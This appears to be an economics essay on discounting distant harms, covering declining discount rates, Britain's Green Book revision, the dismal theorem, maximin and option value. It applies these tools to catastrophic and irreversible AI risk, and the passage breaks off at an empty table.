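If the right discount rate could be either 1% or 7%, the 7% case adds almost nothing to the average present value of a harm a century away, so the average depends almost entirely on the 1% case. Martin Weitzman argued from this in 1998 that governments should discount the far-distant future at the lowest possible rate. He then asked more than 2,000 economists which rate they would use for climate policy. Their answers averaged about 4% but varied widely. Treating that spread as uncertainty about the true rate, he proposed 4% for the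 next five years, falling in steps to 1% for years 76 to 300 and zero after that.

In 2004, the economist Christian Gollier showed that similar reasoning could support the opposite conclusion. By Weitzman's method, a project that costs $100,000 today and pays $1 million in 100 years passes, because the payment is worth $185,000 today. Gollier compared the sums in the final year instead. If the government invested the $100,000, it would have about $270,000 after a century at 1%, or about $87 million at 7%. The average is about $43.5 million, far more than the project's $1 million, so the project fails. This average corresponds to an annual rate of 6.3%, which moves closer to 7% as the horizon lengthens.

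Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010. Both calculations had treated a dollar as equally useful whichever rate turned out to be right. But if investments earn 7% for a century, people will be much richer than if they earn 1%, and an extra dollar will do them much less good. In the simplest version, where η is 1, a dollar in 100 years counts for about 0.37 of a dollar today if the return is 1%, and about 0.00115 if it is 7%.

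With those weights, the invested $100,000 is worth $100,000 in both cases, because the larger sum goes to people who need it less. The project's $1 million is worth $370,000 in one case and $1,150 in the other, so its average value is again about $185,000. The project now passes whichever year the analyst uses for the comparison. Other values of η change the figures, but the effective rate still falls towards the lowest possible rate.

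The argument holds only if a low rate, once it arrives, tends to last. If the rate were instead 1% or 7% at random each year, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the effective rate would stay at 3.9% rather than fall over time.

Freeman and Groom tested this with British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and brief to lower long-term rates much. The possibility that the economy would move into a different long-run pattern of growth lowered them more. Many of the people they surveyed expected growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. In their model, the risk-free rate was 0.75 percentage points lower at 100 years and fell little after that.

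Powerful AI adds to this lasting uncertainty. A scenario in which AI raises growth and pushes the discount rate up to 10% adds almost nothing to the average present value of a given loss in 2126, while a scenario of permanent stagnation adds a great deal. An agency that is unsure which will happen should therefore use a low rate for distant losses, even if it thinks rapid growth is more likely.

### Britain's Green Book

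Britain introduced falling rates in 2003, and many other governments followed. They appear in the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public projects and regulations. When the Treasury announced a review in HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025), the schedule was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. The Treasury's long-term schedule then fell further, to 2% for years 126 to 200, 1.5% for years 201 to 300 and 1% beyond that. Each rate applies only to its own years, so the present value of £1 million in 100 years was:

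£1 million ÷ (1.035^30 × 1.03^45 × 1.025^25) = about £51,000

In its *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), HM Treasury had officials repeat the discounting calculation without the 0.5% included in the rate for pure time preference when a project's effects were more than 50 years away and involved very large and practically irreversible transfers of wealth between generations.

Freeman and Groom reported in June 2026. They found the Treasury's growth figure out of date, since the 2% was an average for 1949 to 1999, and they cut it to 1.5%. They kept ρ at 0.5% and raised η from 1 to 1.25, so that officials would use the same number when comparing rich and poor people alive today. Finally, they took off 0.5% for the chance of a severe economic collapse, which gives a society more reason to put something aside:

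0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

They did not think the formula justified that much precision. Inflation-linked government bonds yielded about 2%, and their survey and foreign guidance supported a similar rate, so they rounded the formula's result up to 2%. They then added 1 percentage point for risk, for a total of 3%.

The extra 1% resembles the old allowance for catastrophe but has a different justification. Freeman and Groom point out that the old allowance combined existential risk, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, without stating how much was for each. They include the 1% because most public projects bring the greatest benefits when the economy is already doing well. A new railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom.

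The old guidance raised the discount rate to account for the chance of catastrophe, which made the future count for less, while the new formula lowers the rate to account for the chance of economic disaster. Both adjustments can be right because they concern different disasters. A benefit planned for 2100 is wasted if nobody survives, but if people survive in poverty, they need it more than richer people would. The new 0.5% reduction is based on the survivors' poverty, so it does not measure extinction risk.

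Freeman and Groom also proposed a lower schedule for "social insurance" projects, which help most when society is in serious trouble. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. The schedule starts at 1.5%, because a risk premium of −0.5% replaces the usual 1%.

The table compares the rules for a loss of 1 million, in dollars or pounds, 100 years from now.

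| Rule | Discount rates | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 edition, higher rate | 7% | 1,150 |
| US, 2003 edition, lower rate | 3% | 52,000 |
| US, 2023 edition, before its later decline | 2% | 138,000 |
| UK until October 2026 | 3.5%, 3%, 2.5% | 51,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects | 3%, 2.5%, 2.25% | 78,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | 1.5%, 1%, 0.75% | 339,000 |

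The type of project affects present value more than the change in the standard rate does. Moving from the old British schedule to the proposed one raises the present value by about half, while reclassifying a project as social insurance more than quadruples it.

A safeguard against AI-assisted attacks on power grids would fit the description of social insurance well, since its benefits would come when the country was in crisis. Social insurance gets a lower discount rate because poorer survivors value help more. This reasoning applies less well to a safeguard against extinction, because extinction would leave no survivors.

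Parashuraman reported for Reuters in September 2026 that the Treasury would cut the standard rate to 3% to give transport, housing and social projects a "fairer hearing". The Chancellor confirmed the cut in the October Budget. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

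With falling discount rates, officials may reverse a decision even if nothing about the project has changed. Under the proposed schedule, they discount the step from year 40 to year 41 at 2.5% today, but in a new appraisal in year 40 they will discount the same step at 3%. A project that returns 2.75% over that year therefore passes today and fails later. The reversal makes sense only if officials have learned something in the meantime, for example that growth did not slow down after all. A later government could use the same manual to cancel today's promises to pay for safety work decades from now.

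### Health and lives

Freeman and Groom propose that officials convert health into money, in which case the result depends on how fast the money value of health rises. They accept 2% a year as a default, but want officials to measure how much more people pay for health as their incomes grow.

That figure greatly affects how much distant deaths count. Under the proposed standard schedule, a million deaths 100 years from now count as much as 563,000 deaths today if the money value of a life rises by 2% a year, but only 345,000 if it rises by 1.5%, in line with the new growth forecast. The difference comes from the estimate of benefits, so a reader who checks only the discount rate would miss it.

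Hayden Holmes, in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, doubts that health should be discounted in the same way as money. People cannot save or lend a year of good health as they can £100. He thinks many would accept slightly worse health now for better health in old age, the opposite of impatience. This is a reason to doubt that a rate taken from financial choices reflects how people value health over time. It is less relevant to whether a death in 2126 should count for less than a death today, because that comparison is between different people.

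### Radioactive waste

The United States set limits on harm from radioactive waste that apply, without discounting, to people thousands of years from now. In 2001, the EPA issued standards for Yucca Mountain, the site in Nevada where the government planned to bury spent nuclear fuel. The standards required that, for 10,000 years, a person living nearby receive no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year from the repository, about a twentieth of what the average American receives from natural sources.

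A federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off in 2004. Congress had told the EPA to base its standards on advice from the National Academy of Sciences, which had found that the highest doses could come much later and that scientists could assess the site over about a million years. In 2008, the EPA added a second limit of 100 millirem a year for the period from 10,000 to one million years.

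Within each period, the standards treat a dose the same whenever it occurs. Discounting would have made them pointless, because even at Stern's pure time preference rate of 0.1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 22,000 deaths 10,000 years from now.

The later limit is nearly seven times looser, which the EPA justified mainly on the grounds that predictions become less reliable over such periods. The difference could also be read as a discount, but spread over 10,000 years, the rate would be only about 0.02% a year.

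The standards protect each exposed person, so they do not require anyone to add up deaths or choose a value for a life. But they do not help decide whether a slightly safer design is worth another $10 billion, or what it costs to keep waste elsewhere while engineers look for a safer design. The government never opened Yucca Mountain, and most of the spent fuel remains at the power stations that produced it.

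A limit like this also depends on regulators being able to estimate the harm. Geologists can model how fast water carries radioactive material through rock, and regulators can compare the resulting dose with the 15-millirem limit. Nobody has a comparable model of how a powerful AI system would cause a catastrophe. A regulator could still set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster, but would struggle to show that a developer had met it.

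### Appraising a rule on AI

Suppose an American agency wants to require developers to test powerful AI systems before release. Under the 2003 circular, it would compare the future with and without the rule, estimate costs and benefits for each year, and discount them at 3% and 7%. It could also apply a lower rate because the rule affects later generations. If the rule's yearly effects exceeded $1 billion, the agency would also have to analyse the uncertainty formally, using probabilities. Executive Order 14192 separately requires an agency proposing a new rule to identify ten existing rules to remove.

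If the agency cannot estimate how much the rule reduces the risk, the circular suggests calculating how large the reduction would have to be to justify the rule. Suppose the tests cost $2 billion today and might prevent a $1 trillion disaster in 50 years. At 3%, the disaster has a present value of about $228 billion, so the rule breaks even if it lowers the probability by about 0.9 percentage points. At 7%, the present value is about $34 billion and the required reduction is 5.9 points. Under the social insurance schedule, it would be about 0.4 points. An agency that thinks testing would lower the risk by 2 points could therefore justify the rule at 3% but not at 7%.

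A British department would have to do a similar appraisal, because HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), updated in October 2026 for the new discounting rules, covers regulations as well as public spending. If ministers follow Freeman and Groom on the largest decisions, officials would estimate welfare effects directly when a policy could change the growth of the whole economy or has effects lasting more than 125 years. For irreversible effects, including extinction and lock-in, Freeman and Groom recommend methods that value keeping options open, since they do not think standard discounting handles such losses well.

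No American or British agency is known to have put a discounted value on catastrophe in a published appraisal of an AI rule. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. It estimated the hours of paperwork this would take, but did not put a monetary value on any disaster the reports might help prevent.

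## Catastrophic climate change and losses without an upper bound

The calculations so far have all discounted a loss of known size, such as $1 trillion in 100 years. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this approach can fail for climate change because nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes would be or how likely they are. He proved that, under certain assumptions, the possibility of disaster makes protection worth an unlimited amount, whatever the ordinary discount rate. He called this the dismal theorem.

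### How the theorem works

Weitzman's model has two dates, the present and roughly two centuries from now. He used it to calculate how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit at the later date. They should give up very little if their descendants are sure to be rich, but much more if their descendants might be destitute.

If an analyst knows the average growth rate and how widely growth varies around it, and growth is normally distributed, extreme outcomes become rare so quickly that they hardly affect the discount rate. The rate is finite and equals the one given by the Ramsey formula, minus a deduction for uncertainty.

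The analyst has to estimate the spread from limited data, and the true spread may be wider than the estimate. If the estimate were exactly right, an outcome five standard deviations below the average would have a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. If the estimate comes from only ten observations, allowing for error in it raises the probability to about 1 in 3,700. A distribution whose extremes become rare this slowly has a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains fat for any finite number of them.

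As outcomes get worse, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises faster than the probability falls, so the worst cases dominate the average value, which is infinite. A higher rate of pure time preference only multiplies this average by a fixed fraction, which leaves it infinite.

A small example shows how the sum can grow without limit. Suppose η is 2, so marginal utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption, is 1 ÷ consumption². Current consumption is 1, and for each positive whole number n, consumption falls to 10^(−n) with probability 10^(−2n).

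| n | Consumption | Probability | Marginal utility | Probability × marginal utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 |

Each further value of n adds another 1, so the sum has no limit, even though all the disasters together have a probability of only about 1%. Discounting by half would make each entry 0.5, but the sum would still have no limit.

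In this example, the value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite, but the expected loss of wellbeing is finite. When η is 2, utility is −1 ÷ consumption, so the disasters add −0.1, −0.01, −0.001 and so on to expected utility, or about −0.11 in total. If the probabilities were 10^(−n) instead, each disaster would add −1 and the expected loss would be infinite too. In Weitzman's model, the probabilities of the most extreme outcomes fall more slowly still, so both quantities are infinite.

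### Putting a value on survival

Weitzman did not conclude that people should spend everything they have on preventing climate change. He removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. The minimum depends on a figure resembling the value of a statistical life, except that it covers the survival of civilisation. Call this figure λ and measure it as a multiple of consumption per person. With η at 2, the largest share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability p of catastrophe, before any discounting, is:

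λp ÷ (1 + λp)

For a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the results are as follows.

| Value of survival (λ) | Largest share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Weitzman took 100 as a rough figure for an ordinary statistical life, thought the value for civilisation should be much higher, and used 1,000 in his own example. Analysts can't observe the right figure in any market, so the finite answer they substitute for the infinite one depends mostly on a guess.

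A finite value of survival also makes the discount rate matter again. At Stern's ρ of 0.1%, wellbeing 200 years from now has about 82% of the weight of wellbeing today, but at Nordhaus's 1.5% it has 5%. This sixteenfold difference is larger than the tenfold difference between a λ of 100 and a λ of 1,000. Weitzman suggested that the debate about discounting may be secondary to the debate about catastrophe, but his theorem supports that only if the value of survival could be very large.

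### What the critics accepted and rejected

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution was important but thought Weitzman's dismal theorem applied only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, developed the objection that Weitzman's utility function makes zero consumption infinitely bad. Under this function, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would destroy all consumption, even if the probability of impact is 10^(−1,000,000). No society behaves this way, and it is hard to see why one should.

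Nordhaus also doubted that the tail was fat enough. He examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than 50% occurred in about 1% of cases, mostly because of wars, revolutions and swings in commodity prices. But the frequency of falls dropped fairly quickly as their size increased, and he calculated that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold. A value of 4 is at the top of the range Greaves reports from insurance choices.

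This evidence is less reassuring than it looks, because when one country's economy collapsed, the rest of the world could still trade with it and send aid. In a global collapse, there would be no outside economy to help. The record also could not include a case of human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about the climate evidence. Weitzman combined 22 studies with a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils, and estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these estimates extremely crude. Nordhaus objected that averaging the extreme results of separate studies exaggerates the chance of extreme warming, and used Antarctic ice cores to argue for an upper limit of about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2021, the Intergovernmental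 Panel on Climate Change concluded that a doubling would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, so Weitzman's probabilities now look high.

An upper limit on temperature does not by itself limit the harm. Weitzman compared two damage formulas that give nearly the same results for moderate warming. If both are set to give a 3% loss of consumption at 3°C, both give a loss of about 8% at 5°C. At 20°C, the formula that economists commonly used gives a loss of 58%, and the one Weitzman preferred gives 74%. Nobody has data from a world that hot to help choose between them.

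Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in 2011 that marginal utility should have an upper limit, which would keep its expected value finite even if the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it may give more weight to moderately bad outcomes. Antony Millner reviewed the objections in 2013 and found the challenge to the utility function the most convincing. He pointed out that accepting it leaves economists to work out how a society should value a catastrophe.

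The example above shows how much the choice of limit can matter. The disasters in the table add about 2 to expected marginal utility if marginal utility cannot exceed 10,000, and about 3 if the limit is 1 million. With the fatter tail, where the probabilities are 10^(−n), the same change in the limit raises their contribution from about 121 to about 1,221.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) accepted that real willingness to pay is finite, but he worried that the finite answer still depends on obscure choices about where and how to cut off the tail. Weitzman (2011) again said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. The weaker claim, that the answer depends on how the tail is cut off, survives the criticism. An analyst who reports one figure for the cost of a possible catastrophe should therefore also report how the figure changes when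 the worst cases are twice as likely or the value of survival is ten times as high.

Nordhaus's point about policy is harder to answer, because the theorem contains no policy and so cannot show that any particular policy is worthwhile. If an asteroid could destroy civilisation and nobody could deflect it, the expected loss would be enormous, but the right amount to spend on deflection would be zero. An analyst therefore needs to know both how bad the disaster would be and how much a measure would reduce the risk.

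### When several catastrophes threaten at once

A society that took every such threat seriously might not be able to afford to prevent them all. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that averting every catastrophe may be a mistake even when averting each one on its own passes a cost-benefit test.

In one of their examples, two catastrophes will certainly happen later unless people prevent them. Each would halve consumption, and preventing each costs 35% of consumption both today and later. With no discounting and η set to 2, welfare is the sum of −1 ÷ consumption at the two dates, so values closer to zero are better.

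| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

People facing both threats would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to remove one of them. Preventing either one costs 35%, so it is worth doing. But after paying for the first, they would give up only 33% of what remains to remove the second, which is less than the cost, so the best choice is to prevent exactly one.

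If only one catastrophe existed, people would again pay no more than 33%, and prevention would fail the test. The background threat of a second catastrophe makes prevention worthwhile because it makes the future poorer, which raises the value of whatever people can save.

Dealing with the worst threat first can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes in which preventing the first has by far the highest ratio of benefit to cost. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, but the best plan is to prevent only the other two. A finance ministry that appraises pandemic defences, climate policy and AI safety in separate departments could therefore choose the wrong combination, even if each department's calculations are correct.

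The result applies to projects that are large compared with the economy, or to many small ones that add up. It gives a government that has already paid for a vaccine factory little reason to reject a $100 million laboratory for testing AI systems.

### Probabilities that nobody can estimate

Martin and Pindyck assume that society knows how often each catastrophe would occur. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where no one can estimate them reliably. Expected values are hard to calculate under uncertainty, and some writers would use a different decision rule.

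The best-known rule for making decisions without estimating probabilities is maximin, which recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that allowing an AI system would gain $500 billion if all goes well and lose $1 trillion if it does not, while banning it would cost $10 billion either way. Maximin recommends the ban because losing $10 billion is better than losing $1 trillion.

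Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, made a limited case for maximin in his 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe*. He thought regulators should normally use cost-benefit analysis, but that it could be reasonable to focus on the worst case when they cannot assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and removing it would not cost too much.

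Those conditions deal with an objection to strict maximin. If the worst loss from allowing the AI system were $11 billion instead of $1 trillion, the rule would still require the ban, giving up a possible $500 billion to avoid an extra $1 billion loss. The economist John Harsanyi made a similar criticism in 1975. He imagined someone choosing between a dull job in New York and a much better one in Chicago that they would have to fly to. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires staying in New York, however unlikely a crash is.

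Sunstein's conditions only partly avoid the need to estimate probabilities. To decide whether $10 billion or $500 billion is too much to pay, a regulator still needs at least a rough idea of how likely the catastrophe is. Maximin also gives no guidance if every option has the same worst outcome. For example, banning an AI system might leave people without a treatment for a deadly pandemic, so allowing the system and banning it could both end in extinction.

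Many economists deny that unknown probabilities require a separate decision rule, because a person who has to choose between two bets reveals some view of the odds, even without data. Weitzman similarly thought that expected utility theory already explains why people should fear poorly understood disasters more than familiar risks, since uncertainty about the probabilities fattens the tail of the loss distribution.

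Leigh also defends cost-benefit analysis in his May 2026 Australian Treasury lecture. He accepts that Knightian uncertainty makes expected values harder to use, but argues that abandoning them would leave governments without a disciplined way to judge the scale of extinction. Insurers can price a house fire because long records put the annual chance at about 1 in 300. No such records exist for extinction, and official estimates may be too low. Leigh sees this as a reason for more prevention, because nobody could learn from the mistake.

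One source of risk estimates for AI is a survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. It asked three questions about extinction or similarly permanent loss of human control, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A change of wording can therefore double the expected loss calculated from these answers. The researchers also had no record of past AI catastrophes to check their judgement against.

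Such figures are too uncertain to set a budget, but a regulator can use them to test whether a safety measure is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is 10%, 5% or 0.1%, and see whether the decision changes. Maximin would treat all three cases alike. Leigh also wants governments to examine how a new technology changes the yearly chance of extinction, as well as how it affects jobs and growth.

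### From climate to AI

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible disasters comparable to the worst climate change. He judged the others much less worrying than climate change, but explained why only for genetically modified crops and asteroids. He noted that evolution has already tested countless combinations of genes, and that astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits. There is no similar reassurance for powerful AI, because developers are building systems unlike any in the historical record. His argument that scarce data leave extreme outcomes poorly understood therefore also applies to AI.

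Weitzman's infinite expected loss applies less well to AI. It arises because consumption can keep falling towards zero while people are still alive and need more. A war or economic collapse caused by AI might leave survivors in that position, but extinction would not. Extinction is closer to a single loss with probability p and value λ, as in Weitzman's finite version. The economist Charles Jones limits the loss similarly in his models of AI. Whether a large safety budget is justified then depends on p, λ and how much the spending lowers p.

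Martin and Pindyck's main result can also reverse when catastrophes can cause extinction. In their example, catastrophes only reduce consumption, so preventing one makes preventing the next less valuable. Suppose instead that AI and an engineered pandemic each have an independent 50% chance of causing extinction. Removing one threat raises the chance of survival by 25 percentage points, from 25% to 50%. Removing the other then raises it by 50 points, to 100%. Each measure is more valuable if society also takes the other, although paying for both may still cost too much.

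If releasing a powerful AI system and withholding it could both end in an unlimited loss, the possibility of such a loss cannot show which choice is better, because an analyst cannot subtract one infinite loss from another. Weitzman raised this problem for climate policy, noting that nuclear power and deliberate cooling of the planet might also have fat tails. Comparing the options requires finite values and some estimate of how each choice changes the odds of catastrophe.

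AI also differs from carbon dioxide in that people can sometimes withdraw it quickly. Weitzman rejected waiting to see how the climate responds, because about 35% of the extra carbon dioxide remains in the air after a century and about 20% after 1,000 years. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours if it notices the danger in time and still controls the system, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the files.

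## Irreversible steps: the Hells Canyon dam and the gradual adoption of AI

Flooding a canyon and publishing an AI model's files are both irreversible. Economists learned to value such choices during a dispute over whether to dam Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon. The canyon is the deepest gorge in North America, and its steep walls and the river's strong flow make it an excellent place to generate electricity.

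In the 1960s, two groups of utilities and the federal government competed to build a dam in Hells Canyon. In 1967, the Supreme Court told the Federal Power Commission to consider whether anyone should build one at all. John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, testified before the commission in 1969. He had assessed dams on the same river in a 1958 book that treated scenery as outside economics, but in his testimony he included its value.

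### Valuing the canyon

The benefit of a hydroelectric dam is the money it saves compared with the next cheapest source of power. Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, pointed out that this saving shrinks over time, because a dam keeps the technology it was built with while other power stations improve. The cost of power from coal, oil and gas had fallen by about 4.5% a year over the previous two decades. But nobody can manufacture another wild canyon, so its value rises as the population grows and gets richer.

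These trends change the effect of discounting. At a discount rate of 9%, a benefit of $1 a year for ever has a present value of about $11. The present value rises to $25 if the benefit grows by 5% a year, and falls to less than $8 if the benefit shrinks by about 4% a year. Two uses of the canyon that are equally valuable in the first year can therefore differ in present value by a factor of three.

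Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, applied this to the most profitable of the proposed dams. Allowing for better power stations elsewhere lowered the dam's gross benefits by 5% to 11%, but cut its net benefit by about half, because the dam had been only slightly cheaper than the alternatives. They then asked how much the wild canyon would have to be worth in its first year to match the dam. They assumed that the value of a visit would grow by 5% a year, and that visitor numbers would grow by 10% a year at first, with the canyon reaching capacity after 20 years.

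| Discount rate | Present value of the dam | First-year benefit the canyon needs |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $18.5 million | about $70,000 |
| 9% | $13.8 million | about $80,000 |
| 10% | $9.9 million | about $81,000 |

They estimated the actual first-year benefit of preserving the canyon at $895,000, with $420,000 from fishing and the rest from hunting. That was about 11 times the first-year benefit needed to justify preservation at a 9% discount rate. A conventional appraisal would have favored building the dam because its unadjusted benefit of $2.9 million a year exceeded the $895,000.

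Varying the discount rate between 8% and 10% made little difference, because a higher rate lowered the value of both the dam and the canyon. The growth rate of the canyon's benefits mattered much more. If they had stayed at $895,000 a year for ever, they would have been worth about $9.9 million at a 9% discount rate, less than the dam. Growth of about 2.5% a year was enough to make the canyon worth more. The estimate relied on assumed prices, such as $5 for a day's fishing, instead of a systematic study of what visitors would pay, but it also left out rare species and scientific research, which the economists could not value.

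Irreversibility matters because a government cannot dam a wild canyon for the profitable years and then restore it. Suppose a dam would produce $5 million a year more than the wild canyon for ten years, and $10 million a year less after that. If engineers could restore the canyon at no cost, the government should build the dam and remove it after ten years. If they cannot, the government has to count the later losses. At a 9% discount rate, the gains are worth about $32 million today and the losses about $47 million, so the government should not build the dam. At rates above about 11.6%, it should, because a higher rate reduces the value of the later losses more than that of the earlier gains.

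Fisher and colleagues recognised that forecasts can be wrong. They noted that a government could revisit a decision to preserve the canyon if, for example, energy costs stopped falling. Energy costs rose sharply after the oil shock of 1973, but Congress still protected the canyon, barring new dams there in 1975.

### What waiting is worth

With known trends like those in the Hells Canyon study, a government should build the dam immediately or never, because waiting only loses the years when the dam would be most valuable. Waiting is useful when the government doesn't know the canyon's future value and expects to learn more about it.

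Two papers from 1974 explained why. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that the chance to learn strengthens the case for preserving land that developers could never restore. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) used the example of a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they have no aversion to risk. This substitution was common practice, and in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) admitted that he had made it himself.

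Suppose a developer can release an AI system this year or next year, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Releasing it this year brings an immediate benefit of $10 billion. From next year, the system will either bring $50 billion of further benefits, with a probability of 0.8, or do $150 billion of damage, with a probability of 0.2. If we ignore discounting for now, the choices compare as follows.

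| Choice | Calculation | Expected value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 150) | 20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 150) | 10 |
| Wait, learn the outcome, release only if it is good | 0.8 × 50 | 40 |

If the developer learns nothing by waiting, waiting is a mistake, because it gives up $10 billion and leaves the risk unchanged. If the developer learns the outcome before deciding, waiting is worth twice as much as releasing now. The option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which is $30 billion here. In general, it is the average value of the best choice in each possible future, minus the value of the single choice that is best on average. It can never be negative, because the developer can always ignore what it learns.

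The discount rate hardly matters in this example, because releasing now becomes the better choice only if next year's amounts are discounted at more than 200% a year. Whether anyone can undo the release matters far more. If the developer could withdraw the system as soon as the bad outcome became clear, before it did any damage, releasing now would be worth 10 + (0.8 × 50), or $50 billion, and there would be no reason to wait.

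The value of waiting also depends on how much the developer learns. If a year of tests caught a harmful system with probability s and never raised a false alarm, waiting would be worth 10 + 30s. The tests would have to catch more than a third of harmful systems for waiting to beat an immediate release. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise treats the opportunity to gather new information as necessary for this kind of option value.

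Investors often measure the value of an option differently. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck subtract the value of investing now from the value of waiting and learning, which in this example gives 40 − 20, or $20 billion. Fisher argued that their measure and the environmental one were equivalent. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* disputes this and splits the investors' measure into the value of new information and the value of postponement alone. Here the information is worth $30 billion and postponement alone costs $10 billion. An analyst should not add either figure to the $40 billion value of waiting, which already includes the benefit of learning.

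The developer only compares averages, so none of this relies on maximin or special fear of the worst case. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had thought, but can fail when people are very unwilling to give up consumption now for more later, which means a high η in the standard model. According to *Information and the concept of option value*, some of the results also change when partial development is possible. That matters for AI because a developer can release a system to some users, or a government can allow it in some industries first.

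### When delay is irreversible too

Waiting can also cause permanent losses. If an AI system would help doctors find a treatment, patients who die during the delay cannot benefit from it later. Suppose waiting a year causes $25 billion of such losses, whatever the developer then decides. Waiting with learning is then worth $15 billion (40 − 25), less than the $20 billion from releasing now, so the developer should release the system even though the option value is still $30 billion. In this example, waiting is better only if the permanent losses from delay are below $20 billion.

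Analysts need to distinguish benefits that arrive late from benefits that never arrive. At a discount rate of 3%, delaying a $25 billion benefit from cheaper goods by a year costs about $0.7 billion, while losing it permanently costs the full $25 billion. Postponing a dam mostly delays its benefits, since the river will still be there next year. Postponing an AI release may delay some benefits and permanently forfeit others, and an analyst who treats them all as delayed will underestimate the cost of waiting.

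Safety measures can also be hard to reverse. The OECD notes that policy costs may be irreversible, for instance when a policy requires equipment with only one use, such as the fishing fleets that environmental economists often cite. A government that pays for a specialised testing centre cannot recover the money if the tests prove unnecessary, and companies that break up a research team during a moratorium may be unable to reassemble it. Irreversibility therefore doesn't automatically favour caution. The analyst has to compare what each choice would rule out and consider how much decision-makers would learn by waiting.

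### Adopting AI one industry at a time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extended this reasoning to a technology that many industries can adopt at different times. Their examples of AI harms include disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. They also suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

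In their model, each industry can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, every industry using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to its quality, because a more capable system can do more harm. Some industries can go back to the old technology, but others are locked in. The planner cares only about expected output minus damage and has no aversion to risk or inequality, so η is zero and the discount rate r equals ρ.

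Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster. If there is going to be one, its chance of arriving is the same each year, so every quiet year makes it less likely that one is coming. Writing μ for the probability that a disaster will ever happen, and λ for the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the belief changes at the rate:

−λ × μ × (1 − μ)

For example, if μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.1, μ falls to about 8.4% after ten years without a disaster and 3.3% after twenty.

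An industry should adopt the new technology when the extra output it gains now exceeds the expected loss from being locked in. Let N and O be the quality of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O their growth rates, k the chance of being locked in, and D the damage per unit of quality. If one unit of quality produces one unit of output (α = 1 in the paper), the rule is to adopt when:

N − O > μ × λ × k × [O ÷ (ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) × N ÷ (ρ − g_N)]

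The terms in square brackets are what a locked-in industry loses. The first is the present value of the output that the old technology would have produced. The second is the present value of the new technology's damage minus its output. Both flows grow forever, so the rule divides each by the discount rate minus its growth rate, as with the canyon's growing benefits.

Suppose the new technology in an industry has a quality of 1.2 and the old one has a quality of 1. The old technology grows at 2%, and ρ = 5%, D = 2, λ = 0.1 and k = 0.5.

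| | New technology grows 3% a year | New technology grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
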